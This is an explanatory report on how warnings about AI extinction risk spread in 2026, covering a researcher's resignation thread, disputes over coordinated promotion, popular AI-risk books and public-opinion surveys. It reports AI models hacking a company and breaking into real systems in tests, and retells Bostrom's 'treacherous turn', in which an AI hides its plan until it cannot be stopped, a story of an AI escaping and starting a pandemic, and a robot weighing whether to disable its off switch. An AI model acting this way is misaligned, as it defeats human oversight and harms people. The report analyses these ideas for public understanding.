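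Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied in less than two hours that "Jacob is correct here", according to L'ADN's *Le tweet de Jacob Coxon, une vaste opération de manipulation ?*. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. The computer scientist Cal Newport found such responses more shocking than the resignation (*Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*). Hubinger was criticising the readiness of a company he still worked for, so readers could less easily attribute his comments to a grudge than those of a departing employee.

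Hubinger did not confirm exactly what Coxon had written. Coxon's time frame ran to the end of the decade, about four years away, while Hubinger's was ten years. Some retellings left out this difference. For example, paddo's summary says Hubinger put the risk at more than 10% for "this decade". The Free Press Journal reports his figure as conditional on there being no stronger regulation or joint slowdown, but the words that other outlets quote don't include this condition. It also reports that Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the risk at 70% on the same condition.

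Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes Benton as an Anthropic safety researcher. But the Wall Street Journal's later profile, reprinted in the Hindustan Times as *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, says that Benton had left in late August, and that he and Coxon had competed on the same British mathematics team as schoolboys. Benton was well placed to know what Anthropic's researchers think, but he was a former employee who already knew Coxon.

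### From X to governments

The thread led American television news the next evening. Within about 48 hours, Lichtenberg reports, the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", a former British Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models. Senator Bernie Sanders, who was already working on a bill to pause AI development, cited Coxon when he invited colleagues to a private briefing, according to RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026). Nate Soares, who heads MIRI, had arranged to see one member of Congress, but at least six came to ask questions such as how much time was left.

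Company heads were divided. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and that weekend he published an essay calling for the leading labs to slow down together. paddo describes the essay as a plan to keep building. The two descriptions can both be accurate, since a company can ask for a joint slowdown and keep building until it gets one. Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported Amodei. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips used to train AI, praised Coxon's courage but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also opposed a broad slowdown.

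The American and Chinese governments were unmoved. A Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop", according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*, and China accused American executives of "fearmongering". President Trump said the only guardrail the United States needed was a "strong and smart" president. He later called the fears a hoax, as RadarOnline's *'This Is More Sobering Than I Imagined'* (2026) reports.

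| Date in 2026 | Event | Views of the thread at the time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 September, evening | Coxon posts; advocates and then Hubinger respond | – | paddo, Townhall, L'ADN |
| 9 September | Coxon tells Axios about his shares | Over 115 million | Mills |
| 10 September | Politicians in both countries have responded | Over 100 million | Lichtenberg |
| 13 September | Amodei has published his essay | 169 million | paddo |
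| 25 September | Reports appear that a publicity firm helped Coxon | Over 170 million | RedState |
| 5 October | Coxon appears on *The Daily Show* | – | RadarOnline |

Published figures differ mostly because reporters checked the count at different times. PBS News Hour reported 70 million on the evening of 9 September, and TIME reported more than 90 million in under 24 hours. L'ADN's figure of 150 million within a few hours is too high to be consistent with either. The count had almost stopped rising by 13 September. Kleine Zeitung's final figure is 171 million people, but X counts views, so someone who sees a post three times is counted three times.

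### Two explanations of the spread

Some critics think an organised campaign produced all this. On the podcast All-In, David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, listed coincidences he found suspicious. Kokotajlo had appeared on Joe Rogan's very popular show the same day, and an acquaintance of Sacks claimed to have seen the Wall Street Journal's article 18 minutes before Coxon posted. Nobody can check that claim, because the newspaper has since updated the article.

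Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term "AGI" and wants to build it, makes the fullest case in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026). He argues that Coxon was a committed "doomer" before entering the industry. Coxon had been a fellow at Newspeak House, a London residence for people interested in technology and politics that has reportedly received money from effective altruist funds. In 2022 he reportedly won a scholarship of about $20,000 from the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Goertzel connects this history with 80,000 Hours' advice to take jobs at AI companies and change them from within. In his view, Coxon followed the advice, then picked the best moment to leave. Goertzel grants that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt" and that the exact size of the scholarship is now online gossip.

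The Wall Street Journal's profile confirms that Coxon worried early, since he had read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school, but it does not fit the rest of Goertzel's story well. Coxon worked on making models more capable, and he carried on when a friend urged him to stop because pretraining might be dangerous. A former colleague remembered him as a "normal researcher" who was not especially vocal about safety. Coxon said he decided to leave on his own, then asked friends and people in AI safety for advice, and they spread his message.

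The best evidence of organisation appeared in late September. The technology publication Pirate Wires obtained an email in which a communications firm, DEY. Ideas + Influence, tried to arrange an interview for Coxon on 9 September. Two people with knowledge of the matter said the firm was working with him. Also on 9 September, Bret Baier of Fox News asked Coxon whether he had worked with any third parties on "this whistleblowing and coming out", and he replied "Not at all". He gave the Washington Post a narrower denial, saying he had not worked with any organisation to promote the announcement before he posted it.

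Even leaving the firm aside, his answer on Fox is hard to reconcile with the fact that a friend edited the thread and he asked ten people to share it, which gives people a reason to doubt his account of how it spread. RedState adds that the firm had already booked interviews for Soares to coincide with Coxon's announcement. If that is right, someone at the firm knew about the announcement in advance. But the firm is not simply an arm of the AI-risk community. Its clients have included Yudkowsky and Timnit Gebru, one of that community's fiercest critics, according to Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'*.

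Wang (2026) made a broader version of the charge in *INVESTIGATION*, an article in the student newspaper the Stanford Review. Wang alleges that effective altruists made a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a slowdown, using the Hugging Face hack, Coxon's resignation and *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from July. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed the letter, which asked the American government to help slow the automation of AI research. Encode AI, where Calvin works, was one of two nonprofits that helped organise it, so some of the people who spread Coxon's thread had indeed campaigned for the same cause weeks earlier.

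Most of the article's other evidence consists of donations, old jobs and accounts on the effective altruists' forum. These ties show that the campaigners know and fund one another, which would be true whether or not they had planned Coxon's resignation. The evidence even includes a past job at the Roots of Progress Institute, which promotes technological progress. Campaigners also normally respond quickly to events they didn't plan, such as the Hugging Face hack, which OpenAI's own models carried out.

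Both explanations are consistent with Coxon meaning what he wrote, knowing people in the AI-risk community for years and preparing the thread, and with experienced advocates promoting it. As one reader commented under the blogger Ann Althouse's post *I'm real and these are my real beliefs* (2026), people who take part in a coordinated effort can believe every word of it. The explanations differ on who started and controlled the effort.

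Dated records could settle much of this. They would include Coxon's messages to advocates before 8 September, his first contact with the Wall Street Journal, the drafts of the thread, and the firm's bookings and invoices. If an organisation suggested the resignation, chose the date or wrote the text, Goertzel would be largely right. If Coxon had already decided to leave before he approached anyone, and the firm began work only when interview requests arrived, the profile would be right. The public evidence so far shows more preparation than Coxon admitted on Fox, but none of it suggests that anyone else made the decision for him.

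Some critics suspected that Anthropic was behind the thread, either to advertise its models or to win rules that would hurt smaller rivals. These critics also repeated the familiar talk of an "EA cult". But the thread attacked Anthropic by name as the company was preparing to go public, which would be a risky way to advertise. Mowshowitz adds in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that AI companies discourage their employees from discussing extinction in public, which they would be unlikely to do if they wanted the publicity.

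### Why earlier warnings reached fewer people

Coordination explains how the thread started better than how far it spread. Kokotajlo's 50,000 followers would account for only 0.03% of its 171 million views if each had seen it once. Earlier warnings also came from better-known people, including Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most famous scientists in the field, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI. When Jan Leike, a leader of OpenAI's safety work, resigned in May 2024, his post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 drew about 1 million in 48 hours.

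Coxon told Wired that the reach of his warning was "basically a question of timing", according to Gizmodo. The Hugging Face hack had made a loss of control easier to picture, and in the week he resigned, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case of Claude breaking into real systems during tests. Lichtenberg adds that Americans had turned against data centres earlier in the year, so many were ready to hear bad news about the companies that use them. These explanations are plausible, but any success is easy to explain afterwards, and there are too few comparable resignations to measure how much each cause contributed.

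Lichtenberg also considers an *information cascade*, in which people copy one another's judgements. Suppose two readers each think a claim is slightly more likely to be true than false, and say so. A third has a mild doubt but reasonably goes along with them. A fourth now sees three endorsements, although only two reflect a reader's own judgement, and the next thousand readers follow without adding judgements of their own. A cascade can start from something as arbitrary as which account shared a post first, so the number of views is no evidence that Coxon was right.

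Mowshowitz's title refers to a different process, the *preference cascade*, in which people already hold a view but keep quiet until others speak. Their agreement is better evidence because they formed the view before others spoke. The two processes look alike on X, and telling them apart requires records of what people thought earlier. Such records exist for some insiders. Amodei told staff of the same fear in his 2022 memo, so he cannot have got it from Coxon. Most people who shared the thread left no such record.

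### Podcasts, videos and films

Other media reach people more slowly but give them more than seven short messages. *We're All Gonna Die*, a long 2023 interview with Yudkowsky on the cryptocurrency podcast Bankless, introduced his argument to listeners who had come for something else. John Sherman started a podcast about AI's dangers after reading a TIME article by Yudkowsky.

Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse took a similar route. A humanities graduate, she came across Hinton's warnings in 2023, started a podcast, *Consistently Candid*, and spent a year in communications at Britain's AI Security Institute. She left to speak without restrictions, as she explains in Shapira's *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?*, an episode of the podcast Doom Debates. Coxon's thread brought her a new audience, and she could already explain what they wanted to know. Three days after the thread,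 she published a note for newcomers called *Welcome, and also I'm sorry*.

Some of this material is sponsored. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, set up a programme to pay for online videos and other media about AI safety. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that by April 2026 the institute had funded 30 projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month. Many of the videos cover how fast AI is improving or how existing systems misbehave, rather than extinction, and some of the creators usually post about other subjects. This is an organised effort to change public opinion, which the institute advertises on its website, but viewers may not know who paid for a particular video unless its creator tells them.

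Documentaries can also put opposing views side by side. Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell's *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* premiered at Sundance in January 2026. Roher was about to become a father and wanted to know what sort of world his child would live in. He interviewed people who expect catastrophe, people who expect abundance, and company heads including Altman and Amodei. Viewers hear each side answer the same worried parent, whereas most people who saw Coxon's thread saw the other side only if it appeared in their X feeds. But films take years to make, and this one reached cinemas too early to cover the Hugging Face hack, which did much to prepare Coxon's audience.

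## What explanatory books do

A book takes far longer to publish than a thread on X, but it gives its author room for a complete argument. Most books about advanced AI for general readers argue that it is dangerous, portray the people who build or fear it, or attack the hype around it.

### Cases for danger

In the interview *Letter from Utopia*, Nick Bostrom described two aims for *Superintelligence* (2014). He wanted people to take seriously the idea that AI research might succeed and put humanity at risk, and he wanted to break the problem into projects that other researchers could work on. He therefore spends much of the book listing the routes by which machines could overtake people, the goals they might have and the ways people might control them, and looking for flaws in each method of control.

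Bostrom's best-known passage, *The unfinished fable of the sparrows* (Bostrom, 2014), is much simpler. Some sparrows decide that an owl could help them build nests and look after their old and young. One sparrow asks whether they should first learn to tame an owl. The others reply that finding an owl's egg will be hard enough, and fly off to look for one. The few who stay behind try to work out how to tame an owl without having one to practise on. The fable explains in a page why Bostrom wants research on controlling a superintelligent machine to come before building one. It cannot show that the machine would be dangerous, because it relies on readers already knowing that owls eat sparrows.

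In Quillette's *‘Superintelligence,’ Ten Years On* (2024), a writer who doubts that AI will cause a catastrophe still credits Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, more than any other book, with making the worry respectable. *Machine Smart*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, called the book's long discussion of a machine's purposes a hash of game theory and speculation. Bostrom also predicted that anyone who built an AI with an adult's grasp of language would already have built, or be very close to building, one that could do everything else people can. A blogger who reread the book for *Book Review* (2026) judged this slightly wrong, since chatbots had been fluent for several years by then.

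Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) for readers who had never followed the debate. They defend one claim, that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) sets out their reasoning roughly as follows.

1. Engineers grow a modern AI system instead of designing it. They adjust billions of numbers until it performs well, but they cannot tell from the numbers how it will behave.
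2. Training a system to succeed also trains it to pursue goals, in the plain sense in which a chess program acts as if it wants to win.
3. The goals that emerge will differ from the ones the engineers intended.
4. A superintelligence with such goals would have little use for people, and would win any conflict with them.

Yudkowsky and Soares support the third step with an analogy to evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had surviving children, yet people crave ice cream and use contraception. They also tell several versions of a story about Mink, a chatbot trained to keep users chatting, which Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* retells. In the simplest version, a superintelligent Mink cages people and makes them talk to it. In others, it prefers artificial partners and kills everyone, or finds that strings of nonsense satisfy it better than conversation. The stories are meant to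 show that nobody could have predicted the outcome from the training target. Kraus replies that evolution had no engineer who could stop the process, test the results and make changes, as AI developers can.

Three chapters tell the story of an AI called Sable, which escapes its makers, starts a pandemic and takes over the world. Scott Alexander, who reviewed the book for Astral Codex Ten, found the story needlessly dramatic. He objected that the plot depends on an invented technique that suddenly makes Sable much more intelligent, which avoids the question of whether real systems would improve that abruptly. Kraus found the people in the story implausible. Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem that was unsolved when the book came out, yet its makers do no real safety testing and nobody suspects that an AI caused the pandemic. Events in 2026 partly support Kraus.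 OpenAI's models attacked another company, but OpenAI disclosed the attack and a Senate subcommittee opened an investigation.

Reviews of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* were polarised. According to the book's encyclopedia entry, David Shariatmadari of the Guardian thought anyone who cares about the future should read its arguments, while Stephen Marche compared it to a Scientology manual in the New York Times. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* (2025) dismissed it as partly "third-rate sci-fi". Transformer's *Book Review* said it should be a wake-up call but was a chore to read. Sympathetic readers also disagreed. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review* welcomed a short version of a case that Yudkowsky had scattered across more than a million words. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* expressed disappointment that the book lacked a detailed account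 of how modern AI works.

### Portraits of builders and believers

Tom Chivers, a British science journalist, wrote *The AI Does Not Hate You* (2019) after spending time with rationalists in Britain and California. The title comes from Yudkowsky's remark that an AI need neither hate nor love people to use their atoms for something else. Chivers explains probability, cognitive bias and the argument for AI risk through the people who care about them. One rationalist told him that he didn't expect Chivers's children to die of old age, and Chivers describes how much this upset him. He also largely rejects the idea that the movement is a cult. Readers learn what it is like to find the argument persuasive, but Chivers came to like many of the people he was describing.

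Karen Hao is much more hostile to her subject. In *Empire of AI* (2025), a bestselling history of OpenAI, she compares AI companies to colonial empires that take other people's resources and labour and justify it with a civilising mission. She covers both OpenAI's offices and the places that supply it, such as Kenya, where workers labelled violent and sexual text for low pay. She treats hope for AGI and fear of it as beliefs that both helped justify OpenAI's pursuit of scale. Her evidence about workers and communities doesn't depend on whether those beliefs are true.

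Adam Becker, a science writer with a doctorate in astrophysics, covers more of the ideology. In *More Everything Forever* (2025), he checks the futures that wealthy technologists promise, including cities on Mars, endless growth and superintelligence, against science. This works well for Mars, where radiation and toxic soil are serious obstacles, but less well for superintelligence, because no known law of physics prevents a machine from thinking better than a brain. In an interview with Hedges, in *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State*, the historian Jill Lepore traces the same ambitions to science fiction and to the technocracy movement of the early twentieth century, which wanted engineers to govern.

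Kevin Roose's *The AGI Chronicles* came out in October 2026. He told CBS News' *Kevin Roose on AI* that he wanted to write a "neutral accounting" of the race to AGI before the evidence disappeared. Roose explained on his newsletter's introductory page that AI researchers did much of their talking at house parties and in self-deleting messages. By default, he agreed not to attribute what people told him. This probably made them franker, but it also makes it harder for readers to check who said what.

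Roose tries to explain why Dario Amodei, a central figure, would race to build AI despite fearing it. He traces this to Amodei's scientific hero, the physicist Leo Szilard, who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction, tried to keep the research secret, and then urged the American government to build an atomic bomb before the Nazis did. Roose concludes that Amodei is sincere. The comparison is also troubling, because Szilard later petitioned unsuccessfully against using the bomb on Japanese cities.

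ChinaTalk's *Kevin Roose on the AGI Believers* called the book "frankly brilliant". The radio programme Here & Now introduced its interview with Roose, *Kevin Roose on the quasi-religious pursuit of artificial general intelligence* (2026), by comparing the pursuit of AGI to religion, as many journalists do. According to Znews' *Cuộc đối đầu lớn nhất trong giới AI*, the New York Times took his main argument to be that the gap between existing AI and AGI is closing quickly. Roose puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at about 10%, which he says is the median among the AI researchers he knows. That median covers only his contacts and may not hold for AI researchers in general.

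### Cases against hype

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, wrote *AI Snake Oil* (2024) to help readers recognise products that do not and cannot work as advertised. They begin by imagining a world where "vehicle" is the only word for bicycles, cars and spacecraft, and people argue about how fast vehicles go without noticing that they mean different things. "AI" causes similar confusion, so they discuss its types separately. They criticise predictive AI most, which companies and governments use to guess who will commit a crime or do well in a job.

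One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples is a contest in which 160 teams tried to predict how children's lives would turn out. The teams had thousands of facts about each family, but the best models did only slightly better than a simple formula that used four. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that generative AI, which produces text and images, is useful and improving. They doubt that it will suddenly escape human control, and prefer to defend against particular dangers, such as cyberattacks, whoever or whatever causes them.

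In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna treat "AI" as a marketing term and call language models machines for extruding synthetic text. They want readers to ask what a product automates, who benefits and who gets hurt, and they recommend ridicule as a defence against sales talk. Like other ethics critics, they see promises of utopia and predictions of doom as two forms of the same hype.

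The argument of *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI* (2026), by the novelist and activist Cory Doctorow, depends less on what AI can do. He calls a person whose abilities a machine extends a "centaur", and a person who has to serve a machine a "reverse centaur". His examples include delivery drivers whose software sets a pace that leaves no time to use a toilet. ICWA's *Who serves whom?* recommends the book to newcomers who want an accessible introduction from the sceptics' side.

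Some claims in these books have held up better than others. A formula that could not predict a child's future in 2024 may still be unable to in 2026, because so much depends on chance. Doctorow's argument becomes stronger if AI works well, since a more capable system can manage more workers more closely. Bender and Hanna's description of language models has held up worst, because such models have since solved major open problems in mathematics, but their questions about who benefits are still good ones.

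### One idea in two books

Both *Superintelligence* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* have to explain why a capable system might use harmful means to reach a harmless goal. Bostrom starts with a goal that somebody has chosen. In an extract from the book, *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an AI's goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. While weak, it can do this only by answering questions well, being pleasant and earning money. It gets better at all three, and people trust it more. Then it works out that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would produce happiness more reliably. If people could still stop it, it conceals the plan until they no longer can. Bostrom calls this a "treacherous turn".

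The AI in the story causes harm without malice, and the story explains why good behaviour in tests might be misleading. To keep it short, Bostrom leaves out how the AI came to have such a literal goal. Developers today train a model on human writing and then reward it for good answers, and any current chatbot can explain that the sponsor would not want electrodes. Bostrom's AI might understand that too and not act on it. Readers who miss the difference between understanding what people want and acting on it may think that an AI clever enough to understand people must be safe.

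Yudkowsky and Soares assume that nobody will know the machine's goal. *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, the online supplement to their book, gives three imagined goals: to calculate digits of pi, to fill the universe with diamond, and to keep a reward button pressed. Factories would help with all three by making computers, diamonds or walls around the button. Staying in operation would also help, as the idea of instrumental convergence implies. Their example is a robot that avoids being hit by a truck on its way to fetch coffee, because it couldn't deliver the coffee if it were wrecked.

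This version suits modern AI better because it applies whatever goals training produces. But it leaves out the risk of being caught. Suppose the robot has a 98% chance of delivering the coffee, and could raise this to 99% by disabling its off switch. If people catch it trying, they stop it and no coffee arrives. Disabling the switch therefore helps only if the chance of being caught is below about 1%. A superintelligence might be that unlikely to be caught, but a less capable system would do better to leave the switch alone.

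How dangerous the idea is therefore depends partly on how AI develops. If systems improve gradually, some will probably misjudge their chances and get caught, and people can learn from those failures. In *More Was Possible*, Collier complains that Yudkowsky and Soares give only two sentences to the likelihood of a sudden jump in ability, although she thinks their certainty depends on it. Yudkowsky told her that the argument does not need the jump. He has a point, since a patient system could also wait while AI improves gradually, as Bostrom's does. But he would then need to explain why every earlier system would also wait, and why nobody would notice.

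Two years before his book, Bostrom stated the argument more carefully in the philosophy paper *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), with qualifications that popular versions mostly drop. He claims only that certain intermediate aims are useful for a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Survival matters to an agent whose goal extends into the future, but a program that can copy itself has less reason to protect any one copy. An agent might even change its own goals, for instance so that others would trust it to keep a bargain.

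Retelling can then lose the idea itself. Brad Sherman, a Democratic congressman from California, cited *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in a June 2026 speech to graduating students. In the published text, *Congressman Brad Delivers UCLA Commencement, Revisits Artificial Intelligence 21 Years Later* (2026), he says the book predicts that a self-aware AI will find humanity "annoying and threatening". The coffee robot is neither self-aware nor annoyed. The difference matters for policy because Sherman has introduced a bill to fund research on monitoring AI systems for signs such as self-awareness and a survival instinct. A monitor that looked only for those two signs could miss a system that resists being switched off just because it has a task to finish.

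### Recruiting members

Yudkowsky's *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which he published free online, chapter by chapter, from 2010 to 2015, has the greatest reputation of any book for drawing in recruits, though it doesn't argue about AI. In his version a scientist has brought Harry up, so Harry tests spells with experiments, tries to notice his own biases and regards death as a problem to solve. Readers spend more than 600,000 words with a hero who thinks as rationalists hope to, and by the end they may want to meet people like him. When the last chapter appeared, fans held parties in many cities.

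Alexander once doubted that the story was a good use of Yudkowsky's time, but now thinks that doubt was completely wrong. He writes that hundreds of thousands of people have read it. He still meets MIT students who publicly credit an adviser for their interest in AI safety but privately admit that it came from the fan fiction. In 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund recommended a $28,000 grant to give copies to winners of mathematics olympiads.

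Of the 111 respondents to the 2024 EA Survey who named the book that introduced them to effective altruism, only five (4.5%) named the fan fiction. More named *Doing Good Better*, William MacAskill's guide to the movement (29.7%), and *The Life You Can Save* by the philosopher Peter Singer (20.7%). None of the most frequently named books is mainly about AI.

The count of five people who came through the fan fiction is certainly too low. Respondents who selected LessWrong as their source often mentioned the story too, but the survey team did not add them to the figure. The question was also about effective altruism, so it may have missed readers who went from the story to LessWrong and then straight into AI safety. But Alexander's students are just a few people whom a well-known rationalist happened to meet. The survey and the anecdotes show that the story recruited some members, but not how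 many.

Recruitment through the newer books is more direct. MIRI offered reading groups discussion questions, help finding facilitators and possibly free copies in *“If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” release day!* (2025). On a page called *Why “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies” matters*, the Center for AI Safety invited the book's readers to join its mailing list. The journalist Garrison Lovely went further with *Obsolete* (2026), his book against the race to replace human workers. In his newsletter, also called Obsolete, he directed readers who wanted to act to Irreplaceable, a campaign group on whose board he serves, and to its national walkout on 20 October. He is giving the group his share of the royalties. In these notices, neither MIRI nor Lovely says how many readers joined anything, and a fair count would have to exclude those who bought the book because they already belonged.

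### Equipping journalists and officials

A book can also influence people who never finish it. Alexander describes the view that a book is a "ritual object" that powers a media campaign and fixes about a paragraph of text in the public mind. Sherman used *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in almost exactly this way when he held it up in a congressional hearing, recommended it and said that the title says it all.

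Sherman was already worried about AI before the book came out. In 2005 he warned UCLA's graduates about machines more intelligent than people, and in 2008 he held hearings on the subject. The book gave him a memorable title and two authors to cite. In a fundraising appeal, MIRI (2025) makes the larger claim that several members of Congress said the book had a valuable effect on their thinking. It does not name them or say what they now think, and their praise may have been politeness. MIRI adds that it remains to be seen how much of this turns into action.

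Interest in Congress was strongest a year after the book's publication, and the cause was something else. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* describes dozens of lawmakers promoting new proposals in September 2026 and links that week's alarm to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. A policy adviser told the newspaper that most politicians were hearing from an actual researcher for the first time. The book may still have mattered by making its authors easy to find, since several members of Congress turned to Soares for answers after Coxon's thread. MIRI also had a draft international agreement ready, which its staff had developed from a treaty text on the book's website.

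MIRI reports that journalists now routinely mention the possibility of a rogue superintelligence. Rapid progress in AI would have produced more such stories even without Yudkowsky and Soares's book. A researcher could partly separate the two causes by counting how often newspapers used a phrase the pair popularised, such as "grown, not crafted", before and after the book came out in September 2025. If the phrase spread, that would at least show that reporters had picked up the explanation from the book or from someone who had read it.

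The main official account of *Superintelligence*'s influence is a case study for REF, the exercise by which British funding bodies judge university research. It credits the book and other work at Bostrom's institute with changes in public understanding and new policy. Universities earn money and prestige from such case studies, so they have an incentive to overstate the effects of their research.

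### Informing the public

According to the same case study, *Superintelligence* had sold more than 250,000 copies by the end of 2020, and media coverage took its ideas to more than seven million people online. The available figures for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are mostly rankings. The book reached seventh place on the New York Times combined print and e-book nonfiction list and eighth on the hardcover list, according to the LessWrong post *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reported average ratings of 4.8 out of 5 on Amazon and 4.3 on Goodreads.

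A ranking compares a book's sales with those of its rivals that week and doesn't show how many copies it sold. This one also reflects a campaign. MIRI held two online events for people who preordered, as it announced in the newsletter item *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the LessWrong post says much of the community had tried hard to get the book onto the list. One commenter wondered what the ranking meant, given how few Amazon reviews there were. High ratings come from people who chose to read the book, many of whom probably already agreed with it. MIRI says producing and promoting the book cost far more than it earned, so it can hardly have been a way to make money.

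None of these figures compares what readers believed before and after reading. MIRI says that strangers now seem more aware of the issue and that interviews with the book's authors have had millions of views, but also that it is too early to assess the book's impact with confidence. In the same appeal, MIRI said it needed to hire someone to measure which arguments and forms of communication work.

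MIRI could find out more with the copies it offers to reading groups. If more groups applied than it could supply, it could choose among them by lottery and question the members of every group that applied, both beforehand and six months later. It should ask what readers understood as well as how worried they were. A reader who followed the argument and rejected it would have learned more than one who became more frightened but thought, like Sherman, that the danger lay in an annoyed machine.

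### Whether popular books harden opinion

A popular book can also make a disagreement worse. Publishers like titles that leave no room for doubt, and readers tend to choose books they expect to agree with. Yudkowsky and Soares compare optimistic safety researchers to alchemists who boasted of turning lead into gold. Bender and Hanna teach their readers to laugh at people who predict doom. Someone who reads only one of these books learns to see the other side's errors as part of the problem. Alexander, who disagrees with Yudkowsky on much, still dismisses most common objections to AI risk as "insane moon arguments".

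Explanatory books help outsiders criticise an argument by setting it out in one place. Before 2025, a critic of Yudkowsky had to find his case among hundreds of blog posts and could always be told to read more of them. Once it was in a 256-page book, Kraus could identify three questions it leaves open: how hard it is to give a superintelligence the right goals, whether one with the wrong goals would actually win, and what people will do before it exists. Collier could point out that the book does not defend the idea of a sudden jump in AI capabilities. *Contra Collier on IABIED* replied to her in the book's defence and welcomed critics who had argued with it on subjects from neuron speeds to the rate at which larger models improve.

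Readers have caught errors on the other side as well. Hao wrote that a data centre Google planned in Chile could use over a thousand times as much water as the people of the surrounding district. Because the claim was specific, the blogger Andy Masley was able to check it in 2025, and he found the figure about a thousand times too high. Hao acknowledged the mistake, which came from a mix-up of units, and began correcting it.

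The defence shows more convincingly that books improve the debate than that they improve their readers' opinions. People who bought an early copy of *Empire of AI* may never hear of the correction. Several of the most careful critics of Yudkowsky and Soares also came from communities close to theirs. Collier is a rationalist who worries about superintelligence, and Kraus used to work at the Center for AI Policy, which campaigned for rules on advanced AI. Some reviewers less connected to those communities judged the book mainly by its tone, and comparing it to a Scientology manual doesn't test its claims. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* sensibly objects that when authors say everyone is about to die, a reviewer's main job is to find out whether they are right.

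Reading groups could do more than most reviewers to keep opinions from becoming fixed. A group could read *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* alongside *AI Snake Oil*, in which two computer scientists take AI seriously but give reasons to doubt that it will escape control. The group's members would then have to decide which premise they disagreed about.

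## What the public knows and believes about AI risk

Surveys suggest that very few American adults could say what effective altruism is, but that most worry about AI and about a third see a serious danger of human extinction from it.

### How many people know of effective altruism

Between February and April 2025, Rethink Priorities surveyed about 5,600 US adults for Pulse, its study of public attitudes to charity and related causes. It asked them which terms on a list they had heard of, and estimates from the answers that 12% of US adults would claim to have heard of effective altruism. Many such claims are wrong, because people think they recognise a phrase when they know only the individual words. About 8% said they had heard of "globally neutral advocacy", a term the researchers had made up.

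The survey therefore required people who selected effective altruism to say whether they had at least a basic understanding of it. Those who said yes had to explain it briefly. Under the strict standard, an explanation passed only if it clearly mentioned either a core idea, such as doing as much good as possible through charity or careers, or a person or scandal connected with the movement. Copied definitions failed. About 1% of adults passed the strict standard, and 1–2% passed a looser one that allowed vaguer answers.

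If 2% of adults really know the term, 10 of the 12 percentage points, or 83%, are mistaken claims. If only 1% know it, the share is 92%. Both figures may be slightly too high, since someone who had seen the name in a headline but couldn't explain it would have made a true claim and still failed. *Pulse 2024* (Jamie E and Moss, 2024) reports almost the same result from the first round of the survey, in 2024.

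Related names were no better known. Only 5% claimed to have heard of longtermism, fewer than claimed to know the invented term, and about as many claimed to know of Nick Bostrom as of a made-up person. By contrast, 62% had heard of OpenAI. The survey took place well before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, and the arguments about effective altruism that followed may have made the movement better known.

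### Concern about AI in late 2026

Many more people have opinions about AI itself. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a late-September poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling centre at the University of Chicago. In the poll, 64% said AI was developing too quickly and 8% said too slowly. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said too quickly.

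*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser 2026) compares five surveys of attitudes to AI. Critics of AI outnumbered supporters in all five, though the wording of the question changed the size of the gap. When Pew asked how the growing use of AI in daily life made people feel, 52% said more concerned than excited, 9% said more excited than concerned, and 37% said equally both. Ipsos offered no middle answer, and 57% called AI bad for society while 42% called it good.

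Roser used only surveys that chose people at random, and excluded polls of online panels that anyone can join. Such polls can be badly wrong. In one, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but when Pew put the same question to a random sample, 3% did.

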